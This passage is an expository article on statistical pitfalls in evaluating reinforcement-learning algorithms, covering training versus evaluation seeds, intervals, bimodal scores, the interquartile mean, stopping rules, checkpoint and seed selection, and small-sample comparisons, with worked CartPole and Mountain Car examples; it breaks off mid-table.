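Running more test episodes takes far less computation than training more agents. Training each CartPole agent took about 1.43 million simulated steps, the equivalent of 2,860 full-length test episodes. Testing each agent for 200 episodes instead of 20 would have added at most 90,000 steps, or 6%, which would have been worthwhile even for a small gain. Training seven more agents would have more than tripled the computation, but it was the only way to bring the standard error down to 6 points.

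More test episodes can make a misused interval less likely to contain the algorithm's true average. If the estimates above are right, a Wilson interval from three agents and 60 episodes contains that average about 71% of the time, not 95%. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the interval would be less than four percentage points wide and would contain the true average only about 14% of the time, because the extra episodes narrow the interval around the average of those three agents rather than the algorithm's.

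### Agents that agree more closely than chance

Other results in the same paper look much more consistent. In DoorKey, a grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The three DoorKey agents succeeded in 12, 13 and 11 of their 20 test episodes. The third task was an 8x8 grid in which the agent moves by sending pairs of numbers.

| Task | Successes out of 20 | Overall | Wilson interval (60 episodes) | t interval (3 agents) |
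|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6, 14, 9 | 48% | 36–61% | 0–99% |
| 8x8 grid | 18, 13, 19 | 83% | 72–91% | 43–100% |
| DoorKey | 12, 13, 11 | 60% | 47–71% | 48–72% |

(The calculated t interval for the 8x8 grid extends to 123%, a sign that the formula, which assumes bell-shaped scores, fits poorly near the limits.)

One way to judge such differences is to divide the variance of the agents' scores by the variance expected from independent draws, so that a ratio of 1 means no more spread than chance would produce. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports a ratio of this kind for robot-arm policies. For Hou and colleagues' agents, the ratio is 3.3 on CartPole and 3.7 on the 8x8 grid. Three agents with the same true success rate would show a spread as large as the CartPole agents' only about 4% of the time, so the CartPole agents' true success rates probably differ.

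For DoorKey the ratio is only 0.2. Identical agents with a true success rate of 60% would have scores with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/20) ≈ 11 points, but the three scores have one of 5 points. Subtracting the test noise from their variance gives a negative between-agent variance:

```
0.0025 − 0.0125 = −0.0100
```

Reveron-Fonseca reports negative variance estimates as zero, a common convention because a variance can't be negative. The zero here means that test noise happened to make the scores closer than usual, not that the agents are identical. Test noise can also cancel real differences, for example when the best agent has an unlucky test and the worst has a lucky one.

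The evidence for stability is weak because scores this close are not very unusual even when agents do differ. Assume that the algorithm's average is 60% and that true success rates follow a bell curve. The chance that three agents score at least as close together as 12, 13 and 11 is then:

```
agents identical:                     about 22%
agents differ with SD 10 points:      about 13%
agents differ with SD 15 points:      about 9%
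```

A perfectly stable algorithm is only about two and a half times as likely to produce this result as one whose agents typically differ from the average by 15 points. A reader who doubted the algorithm's stability beforehand should still doubt it. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If one training run in 20 goes badly wrong, there is about an 86% chance (0.95³) that none of three runs will. *CRAX* (2026), which compared 3 and 20 training seeds on simulated robot tasks, likewise warns that small numbers of seeds can understate the variance.

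The luck also affects the t interval. For DoorKey, the t interval of 48% to 72% is almost the same as the Wilson interval, as if training added no uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the three scores had been the 11 points that chance alone typically produces, the t interval would have been 33% to 87%.

### What "10 seeds" can mean

In a paper, "10 seeds" may mean ten trained agents or ten tests of one agent. With the CartPole estimates above and 1,000 test episodes per seed, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 points across ten agents, compared with about 1.5 points across ten tests of one agent. A reader who mistook the tests for agents would think the algorithm about eleven times as consistent as it is.

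Seed numbers don't show whether a seed was used for training or evaluation. In some tables, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses 42, 1024 and 65536 as training seeds for three separate runs. In others, it uses the same numbers as evaluation seeds for a single model trained with seed 42. The paper labels the tables, but the phrase "three seeds" alone could mean either.

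*Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) trains each version of a robot controller once and tests it on three groups of 500 episodes with different evaluation seeds. The 1,500 episodes measure that trained controller well, but they give no information about how a second training run would turn out.

Models trained with the same method but different seeds can score very differently. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trained a language model three times this way, and the three models scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test. The paper also warns that repeating a test with no randomness gives the same score every time, so a standard deviation of zero shows only that the test is repeatable. Ten runs of a fixed policy from the same CartPole starting state would have the same problem.

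In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), each of five seeds determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training data and the randomness in testing. The spread across seeds therefore includes both variation between trained agents and variation between test episodes of the same agent. This spread is suitable for judging the algorithm, but a reader can't separate the two sources of variation without scores for individual episodes.

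The ten seeds behind DeRieux and Saad's frozen-lake scores were evaluation seeds, so the sample size for judging their algorithm is four, the number of training seeds. *LocusRL* (2026) makes the same distinction explicitly. It compares two versions of a game-playing algorithm, with three training seeds per version and 60 test games per agent, and says that the 360 games do not increase the number of independent training runs.

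Seed numbers can also overlap by accident. In LocusRL, an early set of tests used evaluation seeds that started ten above each training seed. Training had already used the next 199 numbers, so the tests repeated random draws from training and had to be replaced. Hou and colleagues kept their test seeds well apart from their training seeds, but their training seeds overlap with one another. The agent with seed *m* used the number 1000*m* + *i* to set the starting state of training episode *i*. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the first CartPole agent's 1,507,125 training steps took at least 3,015 episodes and reached numbers above 6,000. The other two agents started at 4,000 and 5,000. The three therefore trained on many of the same starting states, although their networks and random actions differed. This probably had little effect, but if anything it would make the agents more alike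 than fully independent agents would be.

### An interval over episodes, labelled as one

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents on the standard CartPole with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. In tests of 20 episodes each, four agents averaged the maximum of 500 steps and the other four averaged between 130 and 201. Treating the eight agents as the sample gives an average of 327 steps and a t interval from 171 to 483. (Even that is only a rough guide, because the scores form two clusters and no agent was close to the average.)

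Liu states that the paper's own intervals cover variation between test episodes, not between seeds. Liu extracted simple rules from the eight agents' behaviour, combined them into one policy, and tested it on 100 starting states. The policy averaged 206 steps, 42 more than the agent with the best training record, and the 95% interval for this difference was 24 to 62. To calculate the interval, Liu kept the agents the same, repeatedly drew 100 episodes at random from the 100 test episodes, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the average difference varied.

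The label matters because the result depends heavily on which agent the combined policy is compared with. Against any of the four agents that always reached 500 steps, the combined policy was 294 steps worse, with an interval of 278 to 309. Both intervals exclude zero and are sound for these particular policies on new starting states, but they don't show how well the method of combining agents works in general. Each combined policy needs a group of eight agents, so Liu's study has a sample of one for that question, and a second data point would require training eight more agents.

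## What three, five or ten agents reveal about one algorithm

Suppose 80% of an algorithm's training runs produce a CartPole agent that balances the pole for the full 500 steps, and the other 20% produce one that drops it after 10. The algorithm's true average is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 10 = 402 steps, but any single run produces an agent that scores either 500 or 10.

A study with three agents can't even report 402, because only four results are possible:

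| Failures among three agents | Probability | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 500 steps |
| 1 | 38% | 337 |
| 2 | 10% | 173 |
| 3 | 1% | 10 |

The algorithm would wrongly appear perfect in about half of such studies. In most of the others, it would appear mediocre, even though it never produces a mediocre agent.

### Scores with two peaks

Some real algorithms behave much like this. In the work that Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *RLDiscover*, a language model rewrites the code of learning algorithms, and the system keeps the versions that train the best agents. One of the results was a new version of DQN for Mountain Car, where the return is minus the number of steps and the limit is 200. Three agents trained with it averaged −178.6. Li and colleagues later trained ten agents with the same code, and these averaged −144.9. The ten returns, from best to worst, were:

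```
−120.6  −120.7  −124.4  −124.8  −128.8
−134.7  −141.2  −153.9  −200.0  −200.0
```

Eight of the ten agents learned to reach the goal, averaging 131 steps, and the other two never reached it. In the earlier test, two of the three agents had failed, so the third must have scored about 400 − 3 × 178.6 = −135.8, similar to the eight successful ones.

The ten returns also show what other three-agent studies might have found. There are 120 ways to choose three agents from ten. In 56 of them, all three agents succeed and the average return is typically about −131. In another 56, one agent fails and the average is about −154. In the remaining 8, two fail and the average is about −177. The difference between −131 and −154 depends only on whether the three include a failed agent, but it would look like a difference between two algorithms.

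Sometimes a minority of the agents accounts for a high average. On a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it, three agents trained with another of the rewritten algorithms scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Their average of 964.7 is 141 times the original algorithm's average of 6.8, but two of the three scored below 6.8. Li and colleagues say this result should be read as a solution that "sometimes trains".

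Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 ordinary DQN agents on Mountain Car, enough to see the shape of the distribution of returns. The average return was about −425. Most agents scored around −450, and a smaller group scored around −250. If every agent scored exactly −450 or −250, the better group would make up one agent in eight (−450 + 200/8 = −425), and about half of all five-agent studies would include no agents from that group (0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51).

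Pooling test episodes can hide two groups in the same way. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, used a grid world in which a patient recovers permanently only after the agent has visited certain squares in a certain order. They trained 50 Q-learning agents that had no memory of earlier visits. Together, the agents completed the sequence in 42.2% of their final test episodes. Half of them completed it in most of their episodes, while 16 completed it in 15% or fewer. The pooled figure would also fit 50 agents that each succeeded about 42% of the time. Corazza and colleagues therefore plotted every agent's final return as a separate dot.

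### How many failures a small study can miss

If each training run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* agents all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an algorithm that fails one time in five, this gives:

```
3 agents:    0.8³  = 0.51
5 agents:    0.8⁵  = 0.33
10 agents:   0.8¹⁰ = 0.11
```

The same formula also works in the other direction, for a reader who knows only that a study saw no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a study with no failures would happen just 5% of the time:

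```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
1 − p    = 0.05^(1/n)
p        = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Agents, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |

An algorithm that produces three perfect agents in three runs could still fail more often than it succeeds. A researcher who has used it before may have good reason to expect far fewer failures, but that reason comes from the earlier experience, not the three agents.

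Corazza and colleagues also tested their own method, which works out the required sequence during training, and all 50 of its agents learned to complete the sequence in most episodes. They give a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the probability that a new training run does the same, so as many as one run in 14 could still fail. The formula above puts the lower end at 94.2% because it allows only for overrating the algorithm, while their Wilson interval allows for errors in both directions (its lower end is 50/(50 + 1.96²) = 0.929).

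When some agents do fail, a Wilson interval on the number of failures shows how uncertain the failure rate is. Two failures in ten, as on Mountain Car, give an interval of 6% to 51%. The calculation counts each agent once, so it avoids pseudoreplication.

The formula can also help in planning a study. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) agents, rounded up:

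```
one run in 5 fails:     14 agents
one run in 10 fails:    29 agents
one run in 20 fails:    59 agents
```

Large tasks often require too much computing for this many runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) estimates that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. That is a good reason to use few runs on Atari, but it doesn't apply to CartPole or the frozen lake, where 59 training runs take about an hour if each takes a minute.

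### Why the interval often misses too

A confidence interval might seem to protect a reader from these mistakes, but its width depends on how much the trained agents differ. In the CartPole example, three perfect agents have a standard deviation of zero, so the t interval runs from 500 to 500. Working through every possible number of failures shows how often the supposedly 95% interval contains the true average of 402:

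| Agents | Studies whose 95% t interval contains the true average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Nearly all the misses come from studies in which no agent failed.

Patterson and colleagues show the same problem with DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5% of agents do very badly there, so the chance that ten agents include none of them is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. In their example, all ten agents did well, so the average was too high and the spread too small. Four kinds of confidence interval did not contain the average of a larger sample of 250 agents. A more cautious method, the sample Bernstein interval, did contain it, but only by covering most of the range of possible averages.

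Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 agents were enough for accurate intervals in this example, and 30 for an accurate average. These numbers are not safe as a general rule, because if 5% of agents fail, a sample of 20 would still include no failures 36% of the time, and a sample of 30 would include none 21% of the time.

The *bootstrap*, which many papers use because it doesn't assume a bell curve, was one of the methods that failed. It draws many new samples at random from the agents' scores, allowing repeats, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of their averages. If no agent in the original sample failed, no new sample can contain a failure.

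With three agents, the bootstrap's 95% interval runs from the worst score to the best. A bootstrap sample consists of the worst agent three times with probability (1/3)³ = 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the bottom, and the same applies to the best agent at the top. If scores vary symmetrically around the true average, all three are above it one time in eight and all three are below it one time in eight. The interval therefore contains the true average only 75% of the time, even without rare failures.

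Large experiments have found the same weakness. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm on a set of Atari games and found that they were too narrow with three runs. Jordan and colleagues tested how often the intervals fail when researchers compare algorithms across several tasks. They concluded that the intervals can't be trusted with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task, and they estimate that running 100 would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation.

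*CRAX* reports more encouraging results for small samples, based on eight algorithms trained with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Beyond five seeds, the interval narrowed little on most tasks.

Some of this narrowing comes from the formula for a t interval, in which the factor *t*/√*n* falls from 2.48 with three agents to 1.24 with five, so the interval halves even if the standard deviation stays the same. But on one robot-arm task and one block-pushing task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three agents happened to get similar scores. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

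Five seeds may therefore be enough for a rough average when training on a task is reliable, but they are too few to establish that it is reliable, because all five succeeding is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is every agent's score. Ten numbers fit on one line, and a reader can calculate everything else from them. For the ten Mountain Car agents:

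```
average:               −144.9
standard deviation s:  30.79
standard error:        30.79/√10 = 9.74
95% t interval:        −144.9 ± 2.262 × 9.74 = −166.9 to −122.9
```

| Figure | What it answers |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How much do individual agents differ? |
| Standard error | How far is this average likely to be from the algorithm's true average? |
| Confidence interval | Which values of the true average fit the results? |
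| Tolerance interval | Within what range do most individual agents fall? |

With 1,000 agents from the same algorithm, the standard error would fall to about 1 step and the confidence interval would be less than 4 steps wide. The standard deviation would stay near 31, because the agents would differ as much as before. Sun and colleagues point out that a paper can report both the variation among agents and the uncertainty in their mean, since these are different quantities.

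Many papers print "±" and a number without saying whether the number is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. Li and colleagues report −144.9 ± 29.2 and state that 29.2 is the standard deviation. (It is slightly below 30.79 because they divide by ten instead of nine before taking the square root.) The standard error would have been 9.7, and a reader who mistook it for the standard deviation would have thought the agents three times as consistent. The standard error is also a poor substitute for a confidence interval. For bell-shaped scores, a range of one standard error either side of the measured average contains the true average about 66% of the time with ten agents and 58% with three.

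Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can suggest impossible scores. The same paper gives 451.2 ± 69.0 for a rewritten DQN on CartPole, a range that extends to 520 steps on a task with a limit of 500. The three agents scored 500, 500 and 353.6, so two reached the limit and one fell well short.

Someone who plans to train one agent and use it needs a tolerance interval more than a confidence interval. The confidence interval from −166.9 to −122.9 describes only the average, so it correctly leaves out four of the ten agents, including both failures. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for showing how agents vary, and used them to show the range for 90% of DQN agents on Mountain Car, based on 50 runs.

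The simplest tolerance interval runs from the worst score to the best. The probability that it covers at least a share β of all the agents that the algorithm could produce is at least

1 − *n*β^(*n*−1) + (*n* − 1)β^*n*

For ten agents and β = 0.9, this is only 26%. Reaching 95% takes 46 agents. Turned around, the formula gives the share of agents that the range covers with 95% confidence:

| Agents trained | Share of all agents covered, with 95% confidence |
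|---|---|
| 3 | at least 14% |
| 5 | at least 34% |
| 10 | at least 61% |
| 46 | at least 90% |

The range from −200 to −120.6 on Mountain Car can safely be said to cover 61% of future agents. Scores from three agents provide almost no information about the next one unless the researcher assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and that assumption fails when the distribution has two peaks.

### The dispute over the interquartile mean

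The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With ten agents, a common rule is to drop two at each end. On Mountain Car this removes both failures:

```
(124.4 + 124.8 + 128.8 + 134.7 + 141.2 + 153.9) / 6 = 134.6
```

The interquartile mean is −134.6, and the ordinary average is −144.9. With a time limit of 10,000 steps, the two failed agents might have scored −10,000 each. The ordinary average would then have dropped to about −2,105, but the interquartile mean would still have been −134.6.

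Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for summarising results over many tasks. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that 0 is a random player and 1 is an average human. One or two games with enormous scores can largely determine the ordinary mean, while an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and found substantial uncertainty in the median score even with 50 runs. The interquartile mean had much narrower intervals, so it needed fewer runs to detect a real improvement.

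Patterson and colleagues object to using this measure on a single task just to reduce the number of runs. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN on nearly every task they tried. In Lunar Lander some agents flew off into space, and in Cliff World some learned to jump off the cliff at once. Dropping these agents makes the result more stable by removing evidence of a fault in the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues accept the measure for collections of tasks, where some games are almost trivial and others almost impossible. They report that its proposers told them this was its original purpose.

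The two groups largely agree, but the interquartile mean is now used on single tasks anyway. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to nine seeds within each environment, dropping the two best and two worst and averaging the middle five. If an algorithm failed completely in a fifth of its runs on average, 74% of nine-seed studies would have two failures or fewer, and the interquartile mean would exclude them all.

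Using many tasks doesn't entirely remove this risk. If one in five runs of each game failed, and those runs had the lowest scores overall, they would be the bottom 20% of the combined results. The interquartile mean discards the bottom 25%, so it would leave out every failure.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean together with a *performance profile*, a curve that shows, for each possible score, the share of runs that did better. On Mountain Car, 80% of the ten agents scored above −200, 80% above −154, and 50% above −130. The flat stretch between −200 and −154 shows the gap between the two groups. For ten agents on one task, a sentence serves the same purpose: eight agents averaged 131 steps, and two never reached the goal.

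## Solved tasks, best checkpoints and tuned settings

Training produces a score for every episode, every saved version of the policy and every combination of settings, which is far more than a paper can report. Each score depends partly on luck, and a researcher who decides what to report after seeing the scores tends to pick lucky ones, so the reported figure is usually better than a new test would give.

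### What "solved" means

Many papers say that an agent "solved" a task when its average return reached an agreed threshold. Gymnasium's documentation page *Register and Make* describes the threshold as the return at which an agent counts as having learnt the task. OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page that anyone can edit, defines solving CartPole-v0 as averaging 195 steps out of a possible 200 over 100 consecutive episodes. The same rule for CartPole-v1 requires an average of 475 out of 500. EnvPool lists the corrected threshold of 0.70 for the slippery 4x4 lake.

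The CartPole documentation has not always agreed on these numbers. One version of the Farama Foundation's page gives the thresholds as 500 for v1 and 200 for v0. A newer version from the Farama Foundation gives 475 and 195, and describes 500 and 200 as the maximum returns. The choice makes a large difference to an agent that occasionally drops the pole early:

```
allowed shortfall over 100 episodes:  100 × (500 − 475) = 2,500 steps
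cost of a fall at step 10:            500 − 10 = 490 steps
falls allowed:                        2,500 / 490 ≈ 5.1, so 5
```

An average of 500 allows no falls. An agent that drops the pole at step 10 in 1% of its episodes almost always passes the 475 rule, but it passes the 500 rule in only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of 100-episode tests.

On the lake, the 70% threshold is so close to the best possible success rate, 74%, that luck often decides whether an agent passes. Over 100 episodes, the best possible policy falls below the threshold about 15% of the time, and an agent with a true success rate of 65% meets it about 17% of the time.

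### Episodes until solved

A related figure is the number of training episodes an agent needed to solve the task. To find it, the researcher averages the latest 100 returns after every episode and notes when this average first crosses the threshold. The average goes up and down by chance, so an agent whose expected return is slightly below the threshold can still cross it if it trains for long enough. The figure can also be too high, because the average includes older episodes. An agent that suddenly improved from 0% to 74% on the lake would need at least 70 more episodes to reach 70 successes out of 100.

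OpenAI Gym's wiki ranks entries for several tasks by "episodes before solve". For Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the entries range from 16 to 499,474. The entry of 16 can't include the 100 episodes required by the rule for solving the task, so counting those episodes would give 116 for the same run. The table gives one number per entry and doesn't show how many runs the entry's author tried. One entry for Bipedal Walker, a simulated walking robot, is 0 because its author, ZhiqingXiao, used a preset formula instead of training an agent.

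Counting episodes instead of steps hides differences in experience, as it does with training budgets. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring a maze and building a model of the maze, while a simpler agent finds the goal in 100 steps. The first agent may already be close to the best policy in its second episode, so it seems to learn much faster. The difference might be small if learning were measured in steps.

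### Stopping at 16 successes out of 20

Hou and colleagues trained agents that had to discover what kind of action each task accepts. They ended each training run once 16 of the latest 20 episodes had succeeded. The count can rise by only one per episode, so each run ended on exactly 16, or 80%. The three CartPole agents had therefore succeeded in 48 of their last 60 training episodes (20 each), but they succeeded in only 29 of 60 test episodes with their weights frozen.

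A stopping rule like this can produce such a gap by chance. Suppose an agent has stopped improving and has a true success rate of 50%. The probability that it succeeds in at least 16 of 20 given episodes is:

```
(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%
```

But the rule applies after every episode, so a long run offers thousands of chances to meet it. These chances aren't independent, because each set of 20 episodes shares 19 with the next. A standard approximation for overlapping windows takes this into account:

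```
rule not met in 40 episodes:     0.9651
rule not met in 60 episodes:     0.9378
each further 20 episodes:        × 0.9378/0.9651 = 0.9717
rule not met in 500 episodes:    0.9651 × 0.9717²³  ≈ 0.50
rule not met in 1,000 episodes:  0.9651 × 0.9717⁴⁸  ≈ 0.24
rule not met in 3,000 episodes:  0.9651 × 0.9717¹⁴⁸ ≈ 0.01
```

An agent that succeeds half the time has an even chance of meeting the 80% rule within 500 episodes and is almost certain to meet it within 3,000. Each of the three CartPole runs lasted at least 2,769 episodes.

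The results on the other two tasks fit this explanation:

| Task | Successful training episodes, by agent | Success rate when training stopped | Success rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 383, 963, 1,024 | 80% | 48% |
| DoorKey | 901, 944, 1,447 | 80% | 60% |
| 8x8 grid | 26, 32, 26 | 80% | 83% |

On the 8x8 grid, at least half of each agent's successes came in its last 20 episodes. These agents improved quickly and met the rule almost at once, so they had little chance to meet it by luck. Their success rate did not fall in the test. On the other two tasks, the agents had hundreds of successes before they met the rule, and their success rates fell in the test.

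Luck may not be the only reason the first CartPole agent succeeded in 16 of its last 20 training episodes but only 6 of its 20 test episodes. If its true success rate had been 30% throughout, it would have had only about a 6 in a million chance of succeeding in at least 16 of any given 20 episodes, so either it was better than its test suggests or its policy had changed. The policy had time to change. The algorithm updates the network after every 32 attempted actions, and 16 successful episodes contain at least 8,000 actions, so it made at least 250 updates during the last 20 training episodes. The frozen network therefore includes updates made after most of those successes.

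A longer window would make the rule much harder to meet by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 50% has less than a one in a billion chance of succeeding in at least 80 of 100 episodes. Hou and colleagues also tested the frozen agent on new episodes, which reveals the problem. Their paper still describes all three tasks as solved, and a reader could easily take "solved" to mean more than 48% on CartPole.

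### Why the highest score is too high

Picking the highest of several scores has a similar effect. Suppose two versions of an algorithm both have a true average of 400 steps on CartPole, but a short test gives either 350 or 450, with equal probability. The higher of the two results is 350 only if both tests come out low:

```
average of the higher score:  1/4 × 350 + 3/4 × 450 = 425
```

The winner's score is 25 steps too high on average, although each test is fair. In general, let *Ḡ*ₕ be the measured average of candidate *h*, and let E stand for the average over all the ways the tests could have turned out. Then

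E[maxₕ *Ḡ*ₕ] ≥ maxₕ E[*Ḡ*ₕ]

The right-hand side is the true average of the best candidate. The inequality holds because the highest score is never below that candidate's score. Patterson and colleagues call the difference *maximization bias*. They point out that it grows with the number of candidates, so a researcher can report ever higher performance by trying more settings without improving the algorithm.

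The next table shows how large the effect is on the slippery lake. Every candidate has a true success rate of 70%, and each figure is the average score of the apparent winner.

| Candidates | 20 test episodes each | 100 each | 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 85% | 77% | 72% |
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 74% |

With ten candidates and 100 episodes each, the winner typically scores 77%, more than the best possible policy can achieve on average.

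### The best checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved during training. Lange and colleagues tested the policy on a physical cart and pole for one episode after each of 500 training episodes. They first selected the policy with the lowest average cost, a penalty that depends mostly on how quickly the pole swings up. Across all five runs, this was the policy saved after 74 episodes of the fifth run. It raised the pole in 59 steps in the test used to select it but averaged 70.4 steps in five further tests.

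Some of this difference comes from the starting conditions. Each test during training began where the previous episode had left the cart, sometimes with the pole still swinging, which made it easier to raise. The later tests began with little or no energy in the pole. The tests during training also favoured early policies, because the updates between episodes took longer as the data grew, which gave the pole more time to come to rest before the next test.

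The pole's average angle from vertical while balancing changed much less, from 1.60 to 1.68 degrees. This measure varied little between repeated tests of the same policy, so the selected result owed less to luck.

Lange and colleagues recommend using short tests to shortlist policies and longer tests to choose among them. They retested five policies from this run and chose the one saved after 134 episodes. Its retest scores may still be slightly too high, because they also used those scores to choose it. A new test of the chosen policy would remove this bias.

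### The best of many candidates

Li and colleagues, whose system rewrites the code of learning algorithms, chose from about 230 programs per search. They trained every program briefly with one seed, trained the more promising ones for longer with two seeds, and fully trained the best five with three. They then picked the program with the highest score in the last stage.

This procedure limits the bias as well as the amount of computation. If all the candidates were equally good and the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 230 scores would on average be about 2.8 standard errors too high, compared with about 1.2 for the highest of five. Earlier stages can still add some bias if they share seeds with the last. A short first trial can also eliminate an algorithm that starts slowly but ends up best, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

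Li and colleagues also describe the scores used to select the winning programs as biased upwards, and they report results from repeated evaluations instead. For the nine winning programs based on PPO and DQN, the new score was lower on seven tasks and higher on two. The decreases ranged from 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is the top of each task's range. On CartPole, a decrease of 0.071 would be about 36 steps. The new scores may still reflect some of the original luck, because the repeated evaluations used the same three training seeds as the original ones on eight of the nine tasks. On the ninth, Mountain Car, they used ten seeds. Entirely new training seeds would have been a stricter test.

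### The best seeds

Choosing which seeds to report is harder to defend, because users of the algorithm cannot usefully tune a seed. Patterson and colleagues show the effect of this choice by trying to reproduce published scores for soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, on a simulated running robot. They used 30 runs instead of the original paper's five, and got a lower average and more variation between runs.

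They then found that several examples in the original code began training with 10,000 random steps, which the paper did not mention. Adding these steps brought the average close to the published one, but the runs still varied more. Finally, as an experiment, they kept only the best five of the 30 seeds and got the closest match of all. This shows that selecting seeds can make an algorithm look reliable, but not that the original researchers did so, since five ordinary runs can also be lucky.

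If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of 30 seeds average about 1.45 standard deviations above the true mean, and their scores vary less than half as much as those of the full set. The effect can be even stronger when agents either succeed or fail. If an algorithm fails in 70% of its training runs, at least five agents would still succeed in 97% of studies with 30 seeds, and a researcher who reported only the best five would report a 100% success rate.

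Leaving out failed runs, or rerunning them with a new seed, is a milder form of the same selection. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that do very badly, because certain genes are known to cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning has no comparable justification, since a run in which the network's weights grow out of control is part of the algorithm's performance.

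### The best settings and a second round of tests

Most algorithms have settings that someone has to choose before training, such as the step size or the number of units in the network. Researchers often try many combinations and report the best. The usual remedy for the resulting bias is *two-stage tuning*: they choose the settings in a first round, train new agents with those settings and new seeds, and report only the second round. (A chosen checkpoint needs only new test episodes, because its user will run that same policy.)

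Two-stage tuning gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen settings, but Patterson and colleagues point out that it does nothing to correct a wrong choice. Suppose setting A has a true average of 300 steps on CartPole and setting B has 280, with a standard deviation of 80 between agents in both cases. A researcher trains ten agents with each:

```
standard error of each average:      80/√10    ≈ 25 steps
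standard error of their difference:  25.3 × √2 ≈ 36 steps
probability that B scores higher:    about 29%
```

If B wins, the researcher then trains 100 new agents with it. The second round typically gives an average near 280 and a 95% interval from about 264 to 296. This is accurate for B, but it doesn't include the 300 steps that the algorithm can achieve with A. The narrow interval reflects only the second round and ignores the uncertainty about which setting was better. On average, the three quantities are in this order:

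chosen setting's true average ≤ best setting's true average ≤ winning score in the first round

The first round therefore overstates how good the algorithm can be, and the second understates it, but the second is still the better guide for someone who plans to use the chosen settings. Patterson and colleagues consider two-stage tuning a reasonable place to start and much better than reporting the first round's results, though they note that discarding those results wastes computation. This waste matters little on tasks where training takes seconds or minutes.

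Patterson and colleagues propose an alternative that includes the uncertainty about which setting to choose. They draw a bootstrap sample of each setting's scores, record the highest of the sample averages, and repeat this many times. The spread of these highest averages shows how uncertain the best score is. But the inequality above also applies to the bootstrap samples, so their highest average is, in expectation, at least as high as the original winning score. The method therefore measures the uncertainty but doesn't remove the upward bias.

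Patterson and colleagues generally advise against reporting only the best settings. They prefer to plot performance across the whole range of a setting, for example by doubling the step size each time. A fairly flat curve means that the exact value hardly matters, while a sharp peak means that more values near it should be tested. If the best score is at the end of the range, better values may lie outside it, and retesting the best value already tried would not find them.

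## Comparing two algorithms with few agents each

Most papers that report scores on CartPole or the frozen lake use them to argue that one algorithm is better than another. Suppose algorithm A's agents succeed in 60% of episodes on average and algorithm B's in 50%, and success rates among agents trained with the same algorithm have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a researcher trains three agents with each algorithm, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/3) ≈ 16 points. If success rates are normally distributed, B has the higher sample average in about 27% of such studies, even though A is better.

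A significance test gives the probability of measuring a difference at least this large if the two algorithms were equally good. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers usually call a difference significant when it is below 0.05. Three other terms describe how well such a test works:

- A *false positive* is a significant result for two algorithms that are equally good. With a threshold of 0.05, this should happen in 5% of such comparisons.
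- *Power* is the probability of a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.
- The *effect size* is the true difference, here 10 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the relative effect size, here 10/20 = 0.5.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two algorithms are equal, because a study with little power would probably have missed a real difference.

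### The smallest possible p-value

The permutation test needs almost no assumptions, so it shows how little can be concluded from a few agents. If A and B were equally good and varied in the same way, it would not matter which scores carried which label. The researcher lists all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. Even if all three A agents beat all three B agents, two of the 20 are this extreme: the actual grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped.

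```
3 agents each:  2/20  = 0.10
4 agents each:  2/70  = 0.029
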